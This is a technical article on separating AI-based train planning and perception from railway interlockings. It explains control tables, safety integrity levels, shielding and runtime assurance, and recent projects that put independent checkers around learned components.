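# Separating AI Train Planning from Railway Interlocking

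## How trains are routed and what an interlocking guarantees

A railway interlocking is the safety system that permits a train movement only when the points are locked in the right position, the track is clear and no conflicting movement can take place. People and planning software work out which train should go where and when, then send requests to the interlocking, which checks each one against fixed rules and carries it out or refuses it. Because the interlocking applies the same rules to every request, whatever its source, engineers who want to give part of the planning to a learned component (software trained on data instead of programmed with written rules) start from this division between planning and safety checking.

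Railways need such a system because a train cannot steer and cannot stop quickly. According to Pachl's *Railway Signalling Principles* (2021), steel wheels on steel rails have about an eighth of the friction available to road vehicles, so a driver who sees an obstacle may be unable to stop in time. John Saxby patented an interlocking of points and signals in Britain in 1856. Levers and steel bars carried out the logic at first, relays did so for much of the twentieth century, and most new installations since the 1990s have used software.

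### Points, signals and train detection

Points are the movable rails that lead a train onto one track or another. They have two positions, normal (usually straight on) and reverse (usually onto the diverging track). A motor moves the rails and a mechanical lock holds them in place, because rails that shift under a train can derail it.

Signals show the driver whether to stop or proceed. A signal that guards points or a crossing stays at red by default and shows proceed only after the interlocking has locked a route beyond it. A route is a defined path through the track layout, from one signal or stopping point to the next, that the interlocking can lock for one train. The proceed signal gives the train its movement authority, which is permission to run to a specific location, in this case the end of the route.

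The interlocking uses either a track circuit or an axle counter to tell whether a section of track is clear. A track circuit sends a current through the rails to a receiver at the far end. A train's axles short-circuit the current, so it doesn't reach the receiver. A broken wire also stops the current, so the interlocking treats the section as occupied and keeps signals red. An axle counter compares the number of axles that enter a section with the number that leave.

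A track circuit can show a section as clear when a train is on it, because rust on the rails may keep the axles from making contact. Pachl writes that many railways therefore require a minimum of traffic over each track circuit, typically one movement a day, and that after a longer gap the next train must enter slowly enough for the driver to stop short of anything in view, unless staff can check the section by other means. A planner that always preferred the same track at a station would repeatedly trigger this restriction on the tracks it left unused.

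### A passing loop and its control table

In this example, a single-track line carries trains in both directions and splits into two tracks at one place, forming a loop where trains can pass each other. Entry signal A stands at the west end of the loop and entry signal B at the east end. The loop tracks have four exit signals: E1 and E2 for eastbound departures, and W1 and W2 for westbound ones.

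```
                    ,-- W1 ------ track 1 ------ E1 --.
west line --- A ---<                                   >--- B --- east line
                    '-- W2 ------ track 2 ------ E2 --'
```

Four routes lead in. A1 and A2 run from signal A to tracks 1 and 2, and B1 and B2 run from signal B to the same tracks. Four other routes lead out, each named after its exit signal.

The control table lists the conditions the interlocking requires before it allows a train to enter each route. In this table, points in the normal position lead to track 1 and points in the reverse position lead to track 2. A "points section" is the short length of track over a set of points, with its own train detection.

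| Route | Points and position | Track that must be clear | Routes locked out | Signal held at red at the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | West, normal | West points section, track 1 | A2, B1, W1, W2 | W2 |
| A2 | West, reverse | West points section, track 2 | A1, B2, W1, W2 | W1 |
| B1 | East, normal | East points section, track 1 | B2, A1, E1, E2 | E2 |
| B2 | East, reverse | East points section, track 2 | B1, A2, E1, E2 | E1 |
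| E1 | East, normal | East points section, east line | E2, B1, B2 | E2 |
| E2 | East, reverse | East points section, east line | E1, B1, B2 | E1 |
| W1 | West, normal | West points section, west line | W2, A1, A2 | W2 |
| W2 | West, reverse | West points section, west line | W1, A1, A2 | W1 |

An exit route also requires that no train have authority to come the other way until the departing train has reached the next station. This condition is part of the signalling of the open line.

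Routes can be set together unless the table forbids the combination. For example, setting A1 with B2 lets two trains enter from opposite ends, and setting A1 with E1 lets an eastbound train run through without stopping.

Real tables are longer. *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (Vanit-Anunchai, 2014) describes Panthong, a double-track station in Thailand where one entry route locks out 13 of the station's 20 routes and needs nine track circuits clear. The table there also serves as a legal agreement between the railway and its signalling contractor. Computer-based interlockings can hold the same content as data for each station. The guarantee depends on that data being correct, so verifying it is a discipline of its own. For large layouts, many suppliers use a different method, geographical interlocking, which treats each set of points and each signal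 as a logical element connected to its neighbours. The system searches from element to element to find the path and its conflicts, and it enforces the same kinds of conditions.

### One route from request to release

An eastbound train approaches signal A, the loop is empty, and a request for A1 arrives. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes the four steps a Belgian interlocking takes to handle a request. On the passing loop, the steps are as follows.

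1. The interlocking checks the row for A1. None of A2, B1, W1 and W2 may be set, no other route may hold the west points, and the west points section and track 1 must be clear.
2. It commands the west points to normal, if they are not there already, and locks them against any other request.
3. It compares the position that the points report with the position it commanded. If the motor has stalled halfway, the route stays incomplete and signal A stays red.
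4. It clears signal A.

The signal returns to red after the train passes it. The interlocking releases the route only after the detectors show the west points section becoming occupied and then clear, and track 1 becoming occupied. A single detector that wrongly changes to "clear" therefore does not free the points under the train. The Panthong table requires the same pattern of detections. On larger layouts, the interlocking releases each section of the route as the train leaves it, so the next train can use the points sooner.

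Cancelling a route is harder than setting it. Suppose a new plan sends the eastbound train to track 2 after signal A has already cleared for A1. With no train near, the signaller (the person who controls the signals from a control centre) can cancel A1, and the points are free at once. If the train is close enough for its driver to see the signal change, approach locking applies. Signal A goes back to red, but the west points stay locked because the train may not stop before them. At Panthong the table pairs approach locking with a 120-second timer, and an emergency release takes effect only 240 seconds after the signaller commands it. Railways that follow German principles lock the route fully as soon as the signal clears, whether or not a train is near. A late change of plan can therefore delay trains by minutes even when all the equipment works.

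The last column of the table covers flank protection, which guards the side of a route. While the eastbound train runs over the west points, a train on track 2 must not pull out westwards into its side, so A1 holds signal W2 at red. Pachl points out that a red signal protects only against vehicles with a driver. Where wagons stand unattended, a railway needs either points that divert a runaway or a derailer, which forces it off the rails before it reaches the route. The table is therefore adequate only if nobody parks wagons in the loop.

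An overlap is a stretch of track beyond a red signal that the interlocking keeps free in case a train overruns. The exit signals of this loop are far enough from the points that the overlap ends before them, so A1 and B2 are compatible. Many stations don't have room for this. On a shorter loop, the overlap of A1 would extend across the east points, so A1 would lock those points too, and B2 would be unavailable until the eastbound train had stopped at E1. A planner that assumed the two trains could still enter together would produce plans that always ran late.

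Panthong has two routes that exclude each other even though neither appears in the other's list of conflicting routes. One brings a train up to signal 17, and the other takes a different train out over points 102, just beyond that signal. The first train might overrun signal 17 and hit the second, so the first route locks points 102 in normal as flank protection, while the second route needs them in reverse. A reader therefore has to check every column to know which routes can be set together.

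### A request refused

While the interlocking holds A1 for the eastbound train, a westbound train approaches signal B, and a request for B1 arrives. The row for B1 lists A1 among the routes locked out, so the interlocking rejects the request, the east points do not move, and signal B stays red. A request for B2 then succeeds, and the trains pass each other in the loop.

The refusal depends on one table entry, the "A1" in the row for B1. Most conflicting routes exclude each other automatically because they need the same points in opposite positions, but of these two routes, one uses only the west points and the other only the east points. Train detection doesn't prevent the conflict either, because track 1 is clear until one of the trains reaches it. Until then, without that entry, two drivers could receive proceed signals towards each other. Pachl says designers must provide a special locking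 function for such opposing routes.

Pachl gives three reasons a signal may stay red: the interlocking has rejected the route, it has accepted the route but could not complete it (for instance, because points failed to lock), or the route is complete but the signalling of the line beyond still blocks the signal. If the route was rejected, the operator often only has to wait for another train to clear. If points failed to lock, somebody may have to secure them by hand. Staff can also authorise a train to pass a red signal under special procedures, but they then take over checks that the interlocking would otherwise make.

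A correct interlocking also does not guarantee that traffic keeps moving. Suppose two eastbound trains are in the loop, one on each track, while a westbound train waits at signal B. The eastbound trains need the east line, which the westbound train occupies, and the westbound train needs a loop track, but both are full. The interlocking correctly refuses every request that would move any of the three forward. Vanit-Anunchai calls such states safe deadlocks and found a great many of them when he searched the possible states of his station models. To eliminate them, he had to add rules for setting and cancelling routes. These rules are not in the interlocking table because signallers normally supply them.

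The interlocking guarantees only that a train receiving a proceed signal has a locked and clear path, protected against other authorised movements. This holds as long as the interlocking, its data and its detectors work, and nobody bypasses them. Whoever requests the route is responsible for choosing one that suits the train and takes it where it needs to go.

### The layers around the interlocking

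Railway rules reflect this split. According to Pachl, a train needs two kinds of authority: the timetable, which entitles it to run through the network along a planned path, and a movement authority for each section of that path. Planning supplies the timetable, and the interlocking controls the movement authorities.

Planners write the timetable in advance. During the day, a traffic management system (TMS) predicts where late trains will get in each other's way and revises the timetable by changing the trains' order, tracks or times, or helps human controllers do so. Someone or something must then turn the current plan into route requests such as "A1, now". Signallers did this by hand for more than a century, and in some places they still do. Automatic route setting software does it using the timetable and the trains' positions.

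The way these layers are connected varies between sites and affects what the TMS can do. Modern Railways' *Meanwhile, should we rename ARS?* described British practice around 2018. At the Three Bridges control centre, which covers the Thameslink line through central London, the TMS was to send revised timetables to a simple route-setting function, but no revision could affect the next five minutes. If a train stood too long at Elephant & Castle, three minutes from the junction at Blackfriars, the TMS could detect the problem but not act on it in time, and the signaller would have to reorder the trains by hand. At Swindon and Didcot, a different supplier had put its TMS on top of a more capable route-setting system, which could smooth out small inconsistencies in a revised plan by itself.

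Conventional automatic route setting already has the structure an AI planner needs. Software proposes a route, and the interlocking grants or refuses it according to the control table. The entries in the table's row for A1 are the same whether a signaller, a timetable program or a neural network sent the request, so using a learned planner changes only what proposes the route.

Older software also had problems that this principle does not cover. Pachl lists a malfunction of the automatic route-setting system among the ordinary reasons for cancelling a wrongly selected route, which the interlocking has already accepted because it was safe. The software's decisions could also be hard to understand. According to Modern Railways, the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove collision heard that automatic route setting near London's Paddington station could unsettle drivers by sending them over unexpected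 tracks. On the London Underground, operators on the Jubilee line disliked a program that held trains back for no reason they could see, though a later version was accepted on the Victoria line.

The interlocking secures the train's path but does not control the train, so a driver can still pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. Railways guard against this with automatic train protection, which in Europe is standardised as the European Train Control System (ETCS). In ETCS Level 2, trains report their positions by radio to a radio block centre, which sends them movement authorities based on the routes that the interlocking has locked. Track circuits or axle counters still establish which sections are clear. An onboard computer calculates how fast the train may go at each point and still stop in time, and it applies the brakes if the driver exceeds that speed. Level 1 sends movement authorities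 through transponders in the track instead of by radio. ETCS supervises speed and distance, while the interlocking remains responsible for the path. This division is a European choice. Pachl notes that in the Chinese counterpart, one integrated system does the work of both the interlocking and the radio block centre.

### How dependable the interlocking has to be

If the planner may be wrong, the interlocking must almost never have a wrong-side failure, which is one that leaves the railway less protected. An example is a proceed signal at B for track 1 while A1 is locked. A broken wire that keeps signal A at red is also a failure, but it delays trains without endangering them.

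For each safety function, engineers set a tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), the highest acceptable rate of unsafe failures per hour. Each band of rates corresponds to a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable the function must be. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the related term "tolerable hazard rate", gives the band for SIL 4, the strictest level, as 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is one unsafe failure per 11,000 to 114,000 years of continuous operation. Interlockings are normally SIL 4. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking is SIL 4 and the train door control is SIL 3.

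At the other end, SIL 1 has an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ unsafe failures per hour, according to *Scaling a Blockchain-based Railway Control System Prototype for Mainline Railways* (2021). Functions for which a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or more is tolerable, roughly one unsafe failure every eleven years or more often, fall under basic integrity, which older texts call SIL 0. These functions have no or only weak safety requirements. The tolerable rate for the most demanding function at basic integrity is a thousand times that for the least demanding SIL 4 function.

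*Railway applications* (IEC, 2025), an international standard derived from the European EN 50126, contains the table of grades and sets separate requirements for basic integrity. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, has issued a new edition of EN 50129, the companion standard for electronic signalling systems (CENELEC, 2026). The 2018 edition remains valid in Britain until 31 May 2029, so a project starting there now has to choose which edition to follow.

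For software, the hourly figures are not measured failure rates. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, explains that under EN 50126 a supplier counts only random failures when demonstrating that a function meets its target. Errors in design and software count as systematic. Nobody can calculate how often these will occur, so the standard prescribes a strict development process instead. The process requirements are the same for SIL 3 and SIL 4 software.

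Short, a retired signalling engineer, looked for evidence in service records instead. He estimated about 710 million operating hours for four types of interlocking and for ETCS equipment on trains, with no known accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. Treating zero accidents as if there had been one gives an upper bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. The interlockings account for about 410 million of those hours, so their own bound is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. This is encouraging, but the hours are estimates from manufacturers' brochures, and an unsafe failure does not always cause an accident. A signal can wrongly show proceed when no train is near, and nobody may ever notice. Short had first-hand knowledge of two or three unsafe failures. The EU's rail agency recorded just under 500 wrong-side signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, but its figures cover equipment of every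 kind and age, so they give no rate for modern interlockings.

Learned components fall far short of such figures. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* puts the usual accuracy of AI models at 80 to 99 per cent and gives the gap as the reason why railways do not use AI for functions with high integrity levels. Accuracy counts errors per decision and a SIL counts unsafe failures per hour, so any conversion is rough. A planner that sends one request a minute and gets one in a hundred wrong makes 0.6 errors an hour, which is sixty million times the upper limit for SIL 4. That would rule the planner out if there were no interlocking, but an interlocking should normally either refuse a wrong request or set a route that is safe but unwanted, which causes a delay.

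## Testing whether an independent checker can carry the safety guarantee

An interlocking that refuses a learned planner's unsafe requests is one case of a general design. A complex component that nobody can fully verify makes proposals, and an independent checker with fixed rules accepts or refuses each one. If the design works, the safety argument depends on the checker, and a planner error causes delays rather than deaths. Control engineers and computer scientists, mostly working outside railways, have worked out what this design requires to work.

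### Simplex, runtime assurance and shielding

The Simplex architecture grew out of a problem much like retraining a planner. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) aimed to let engineers change control software safely while the system was running. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller, which may contain errors, with a simple and dependable one that can take over. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

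Sha explains the principle with a sorting task in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A verified layer lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. The layer then checks in one pass whether the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

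Aircraft commands are harder to check because often nobody can tell whether they are correct. According to Sha, it is enough to show that a command leaves the aircraft in a state from which the simple controller can still recover. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

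Runtime assurance is a broader name for such designs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter between a primary controller and the machine, which changes a command only when safety requires it. The primary controller can be a person, as it was in May 2016 when a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up.

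Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent a crash. A state is safe if v² ≤ 2bd, where v is the speed, d is the distance to the obstacle and b is the maximum deceleration. Approach locking exists because a train may be too close to stop when the points start to move. For example, a train at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 640 metres to stop, so 500 metres is too close.

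Shielding applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a shield restricts the learner to safe actions during and after training. One example is a 100-litre water tank whose inflow valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds and can let in up to two litres a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six more litres may flow in before the valve can close.

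For a formal definition, write δ(s, a, e) for the state that follows when the controller takes action a in state s and the environment responds with e. The environment is everything the controller does not choose, such as a driver's delay or a stalled motor. The safe set S is the largest set of acceptable states that meets this requirement:

```
for every s in S there is an action a such that
    δ(s, a, e) is in S for every possible e
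```

The shield gives the permitted actions for each state in S:

```
shield(s) = { a : δ(s, a, e) is in S for every possible e }
```

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment. A state is safe if the controller can stay within safe states whatever the environment does. Current tools make it easy to compute a shield for small simulated worlds. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program generates the model of the environment and computes the shield once, before training. Railway engineers have long written an equivalent of the shield by hand, as a control table.

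On the passing loop, a state consists of the routes set, the positions of the points and the sections occupied. Suppose the only route set is A1, for an eastbound train, and a westbound train is approaching signal B. Four of the seven other routes (A2, B1, W1 and W2) conflict with A1, and two (E1 and E2) need the east line, which the westbound train occupies. Apart from cancellations, shield(s) therefore contains two actions, setting B2 and setting nothing new.

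Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields always leave at least one safe action. On a railway, this doesn't rule out the safe deadlocks that Vanit-Anunchai found, where the only safe action is to wait, because setting no new route is always permitted.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or it can correct the choice afterwards. An interlocking corrects afterwards, always by refusing the request and leaving signals and points unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a learner trained with this kind of correction may keep unsafe choices in its final policy, so the shield has to stay in place after training. A planner trained against a simulated interlocking may depend on refusals in the same way. A million simulated hours without a collision would therefore be evidence that the interlocking works, but little evidence that the planner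 is safe without it.

The proofs behind these designs take several things for granted. For a railway they come down to five conditions.

### Every action passes through the checker

A checker can stop only the actions that reach it. In route setting, nearly all of them do, because the interlocking itself controls the point motors and signals, and the planner has no other way to operate them. Sha also requires that faults in the unverified component not corrupt the checker, which he calls protection. In his sorting example, the two programs run in separate virtual machines.

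The exceptions mostly involve people. Staff may respond to something the planner displayed by using an override, a procedure that moves a train without some or all of the interlocking's normal checks. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion note from France's railway safety authority, treats advice to a human operator separately. An operator with training and other sources of information can question a doubtful output, but not a warning the system fails to give.

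### The checker's view of the world is trustworthy

A shield's proof guarantees safety only while the real environment behaves as the model allows. An interlocking's model consists of its control table and layout data, and its detectors supply the current state. None of this comes from the planner. Detection can still fail, for example on rusty rails, but that risk exists whoever requests the route.

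A project can lose this independence by accident. EPSF counts a learned model as directly involved in safety if a conventional algorithm, already shown to be safe, relies on the model's output. A model that estimated a train's position or length for an interlocking would meet this definition, and its estimates would need their own safety evidence. EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning and calls the note an initial collection of thoughts, but this point follows from ordinary safety reasoning, because a correct rule applied to a wrong fact can give a dangerous answer.

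### The rules cover the hazard

The water tank's specification covers the water level and valve timing but not temperature, so the shield does not protect against scalding. Similarly, an interlocking may accept a route that is dangerous for a reason outside its control table, such as a train too wide for the platform.

The condition therefore has to be tested separately for each hazard. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. For a planner, that confidence matters most where the table has no rule.

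### A safe fallback always exists

When the checker refuses a proposal, the system must take a safe action instead, and do so in time. Hobbs and colleagues look for a set of states in which the system can remain indefinitely. A ground vehicle can simply stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a path it can keep flying, such as a circle clear of terrain.

Refusing a route request is an unusually easy fallback because the interlocking does not have to do anything. Trains already under way keep their locked routes, and the next signal stays red. The planner can also crash or stop sending requests without causing the interlocking to put any train at risk.

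However, stopping is not always the right response. EPSF gives the example of smoke from a fire beside the track. The fire could spread to a train that stopped there, so the train should pass at the highest permitted speed. An interlocking has no information about the fire and could hold a train next to it by refusing a route.

Stopping a train is also safe only if another system responds by protecting it from the train behind. *GeoShield* (2025) simulates a case modelled on the 2011 collision at Wenzhou in China. Lightning cuts off the front train's communication, and the train starts to brake. The control centre does not receive its next status message and, 0.2 seconds after the strike, shortens the following train's movement authority to end at the front train's earlier location. On other lines, working track detection gives the same protection by keeping the signal behind an occupied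 section at red.

The stopped train then has to start again. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska design an autonomous train with degraded modes for this. After an overrun and an emergency stop, the radio block centre can tell the train to reverse or to continue to a safe location. If vital autonomous functions have failed, a person takes control remotely or goes to the train to drive it. On a conventional line, staff may have to restart traffic using procedures with fewer technical checks. A planner that often brings trains to a standstill would cause more of these movements, even if the interlocking never made an error.

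### Checker and planner do not fail from a common cause

A checker is no help if the error that makes the planner propose a dangerous action also makes the checker accept it. One defence is to build the two differently. For this reason, ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking that Alcatel Austria began developing in 1985, has two channels of different design (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*). But according to Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the paper's main finding is that reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on having a simple, reliable core.

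A neural network and a control table have almost nothing in common as software, so they are unlikely to contain the same programming error. They may still use the same layout data, and a mistake in that data can cause errors in both.

### Camera-based perception

Route setting does well on these conditions largely because equipment in the track detects where trains are and sends that information to the interlocking. No comparable equipment detects fallen trees, and a lineside signal without a data link cannot send its indication to an onboard computer. A driverless train has to get this information from cameras and other sensors. According to slides by the German research project safe.trAIn (2025), obstacle detection can at present only be done with machine learning, and no railway safety standard covers such perception. Haxthausen and colleagues keep AI-based perception strictly apart from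 conventional train control and leave movement authorities with the interlocking. Even so, they consider only freight trains, metros and trams certifiable, because they expect obstacle detection to work reliably only up to 120 km/h.

The German project KI-LOK tested what happens when a checker has to work from the same image as the neural network it checks. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of a train driving itself through a shunting yard. A formal model kept track of the train, the points and the signals. At each step, the simulation picked an image matching the model's state from videos of the real track, and the network looked for a signal in it. The simulation then moved the train in 75 per cent of steps and changed the surroundings, for example by switching a signal, in the other 25 per cent.

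The two safeguards tested were a checker and a shield. The checker cut the detected signal out of the image and used conventional image processing, such as contour detection, to look for the features a signal should have. If it did not find them, it rejected the detection. The shield compared the network's detections with a map of the yard. It ignored detections where the map showed no signal, and it stopped the train if the network found nothing where the map showed one.

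Each of the six settings was run 500 times. A run ended when a safety-critical situation arose or the train could go no further. Distances are in model units, and detection counts are totals over each setting's 500 runs.

| Shield | Checker applied to | Distance travelled | Runs that stayed safe | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | 6.4 | 100% | 500 | – |
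| No | All except stop signals | 6.1 | 100% | 500 | – |
| No | All detections | 221.2 | 63.2% | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | Nothing | 247.8 | 82.8% | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | All detections | 216.8 | 63.0% | 0 | 2,094 |

The two perfect scores are no use as evidence, because the network reported a stop signal that did not exist and the train halted almost at once. Surprisingly, in the last row, adding the checker reduced the share of safe runs from 82.8 per cent with the shield alone to 63.0 per cent. With 500 runs per setting, the sampling error on each figure is about two percentage points, so chance does not explain the drop.

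Gruteser and colleagues found the cause by inspecting individual runs. The network detected a signal that permitted the train to proceed. The signal then changed to stop. The network detected the change, but the checker wrongly rejected the detection. The shield did not step in because the train had already found a signal at the expected place, so the train ran past the stop signal. Exempting stop signals from the checker brought the share of safe runs back to 80.4 per cent, which is within sampling error of the result without the checker.

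The checker let no false detection through, but it failed because rejecting a detection was not a safe outcome. The same problem applies to any checker that can reject a warning. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for other systems, because the network was weak and the simulation used still images instead of real journeys.

Gruteser and colleagues planned a better shield and a more realistic simulator. The KI-LOK project ended in September 2024, according to its final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* (Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach, 2024). Driverless shunting has since moved towards real vehicles. Another project, AutomatedTrain, is fitting a driverless shunting system to two prototype trains and planned to present its results at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland.

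### A checker for clear track

The French company CLEARSY built a checker in which a rejection does have a safe outcome. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presented it for the International Union of Railways (UIC). A neural network looks at the image from one camera and proposes the path of the track ahead. The safety controller, which contains no machine learning, then takes three steps:

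1. It looks for the edges of both rails in the image from a second camera, but only along the lines that the network proposed.
2. It checks that the lines run parallel, 1,435 millimetres apart (the standard track gauge), with curves and slopes that a railway can have.
3. It calculates how far the confirmed track extends and sends this distance to the train. If it cannot confirm any track, it sends zero.

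CLEARSY's network was crude, trained on 650 images from a train simulator game and about 90 per cent accurate. If the controller is correct, the remaining errors make the train slow down or stop unnecessarily. Henon says the method suits problems that are easier to verify than to solve, which is also why Sha's sorting example works.

The safety demonstration starts from the requirement that the distance sent to the train always be shorter than the distance that is actually clear. This holds if the formulas are right, the code implements them correctly, the computer runs the code without corruption, and any path the controller accepts is clear track. Signalling engineers know how to demonstrate the first three. The last is a claim about the world, and Henon supports it by arguing that nothing except clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train.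 This is doubtful, because a person standing between the rails or a branch hanging over them could leave both rails visible, and none of the three steps would detect either one. The controller may correctly check that the rails are visible and still have no rule for some of the obstacles that matter.

*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) develops the controller with the B method, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification, and runs it on a safety-grade computer. Lecomte calls it ongoing work that does not address full certification. Such a proof can rule out coding errors, but it cannot show that the track is clear whenever the rails are visible. That assumption matters even more in CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), which makes the controller solely responsible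 for safety. For ECOTRAIN, a light rail shuttle, CLEARSY (2026) describes a different method that scans a section of track by radar and compares the result with a reference image. This comparison could reveal an object between the rails even when both rails are visible.

The KI-LOK and CLEARSY checkers differ most in what they reject. CLEARSY's network proposes a permission ("the track is clear this far"), so rejecting it makes the train more cautious. KI-LOK's network also reported restrictions, and rejecting one removed the reason to brake. A route request is a permission, so an interlocking can refuse it safely. If a planner also sends restrictions, such as closing a track while staff work on it, those messages need different treatment, because losing or refusing one leaves people unprotected.

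### Deciding whether the learned component needs its own evidence

The test applies to each output of the learned component and each hazard separately.

1. List every output and everyone or everything that uses it, including people who only read it on a screen. For each, write down what could happen if the output were wrong, late or missing. If no hazard follows, ordinary performance testing is enough.
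2. Trace how the output reaches the railway. If any path avoids the checker, the checker does not cover that path.
3. Remove everything the learned component supplies from the checker's inputs, apart from the proposal itself. The checker must still be able to decide correctly.
4. Find the rule that would stop the hazard. If there is none, add one or treat the hazard as uncovered.
5. Assume that the checker refuses at the worst possible moment. The railway must be at least as well protected as before, and there must be a safe way to resume.
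6. Look for a single error, in data, sensors or surroundings, that would produce both a dangerous proposal and its acceptance.

If an output passes every step for a hazard, the checker can carry the guarantee for that hazard, and the learned component needs no separate safety evidence for it. If the output fails a step, engineers must either change the design until it passes or show that the learned component is dependable enough itself.

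That evidence can be limited to the results where a mistake could cause harm. In EPSF's example, a camera system sorts what is ahead into no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes for both a human and a tree, so confusing them does no harm. The safety demonstration needs figures only for how reliably the system recognises an empty track and smoke, the two results that do not make the train brake. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) proposes the human driver as the reference for those figures under European risk assessment rules, so a system replacing the driver's eyes would have to be at least as safe as the driver.

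## Dividing the functions and specifying the interface

A conventional interlocking checks requests, moves the points, and allows only the movements listed in its control table. A project that adds a learned planner can leave all of these functions in place, or it can reduce the safety system to its checks and move everything else into ordinary software. Either way, engineers have to specify each message between the planning side and the safety side, and what to do after a refusal, a delay or a lost message.

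### A planner above an unchanged interlocking

The simplest division leaves the interlocking unchanged. A plan execution layer, the software that turns the current plan into timed requests, sends it the same route requests a signaller would. This will be the only option on many lines for years, because railways replace interlockings slowly. According to Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of AI Trains in Germany*, the German network has around 100 types of interlocking, and nearly a fifth of its interlockings are still mechanical. Only 683 of its more than 33,000 kilometres had ETCS at the end of 2025.

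In Germany, people still do much of the work between the plan and the interlocking. *Autopilot für Stellwerke* (Wühr, Schön and colleagues, 2024) describes how a dispatcher decides on a change and a signaller types it into the interlocking's control system as a route control plan, which lists one train's routes and their times. Existing software then sends the route requests. DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, is developing an AI-based traffic management system (TMS) that will produce new decisions too often for signallers to type them in.

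While typing, signallers also check whether the train suits the track, for example whether it is too wide, too high or too heavy. Neither the interlocking nor the new TMS makes this check, so a connection that only copied data between them would remove a safety check. DB InfraGO's Autopilot for Interlockings project replaces the signaller's work with two components, a generator and a validator.

The generator receives the timetable, which the current dispatching system first sends 72 hours before the train runs. The timetable describes paths from the boundary of one station area to the next, while the interlocking works with routes from signal to signal, so the generator has to translate the paths into routes. It compares each route with the train's properties and marks any unsuitable one as "must not be steered", which leaves that route to a signaller. Finally, it adds the times, speeds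 and other data that the route-setting software needs.

The validator repeats the comparison. If it finds an unsuitable route that the generator failed to mark, it rejects the whole plan and deletes any older plan for the same train. A signaller must then control that train by hand until a new plan passes. Shortly before each run, the validator also checks for a newer timetable or newer infrastructure data, in case the generator has missed an update.

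Both components use a logic with three values: true, false and undetermined. One rule states that an electric train needs an overhead line:

```
traction = electric  ⇒  overhead line = present
```

If nobody has recorded whether a track has an overhead line, this rule is still true for a diesel train but undetermined for an electric one. A safe validator has to treat "undetermined" as a refusal, so every gap in the data creates manual work. There are many such gaps. Wühr and colleagues mention properties that no machine-readable source yet contains, such as which tracks are suitable for freight trains, and rules that depend on free-text notes with varying spellings.

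The validator catches mistakes that only the generator makes. It does not catch errors in the rules or the infrastructure data, because both components use the same rule catalogue and the same infrastructure register. In 2024 the catalogue was incomplete and nobody had reviewed it. Preventing these errors depends more on the quality of the catalogue and register than on the number of components that use them.

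In 2024 the project was in the first of four planned phases: concept, laboratory prototype, field prototype and pilot. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Autopilot for Interlockings* (2025) reported that a preliminary project had demonstrated the benefits and that a pilot was "currently being planned and set up". As of that August 2025 report, there were no operating results to judge the design by.

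### Moving functions out of the safety system

European infrastructure managers proposed a different division in 2019 with the Reference CCS (control, command and signalling) Architecture. They moved functions such as choosing flank protection out of the safety logic, which still checks the choice. On the passing loop, software outside the safety logic could pick any suitable way to guard the side of route A1, and the safety logic would only have to confirm that the guard was in place. A poor choice would hold up other trains.

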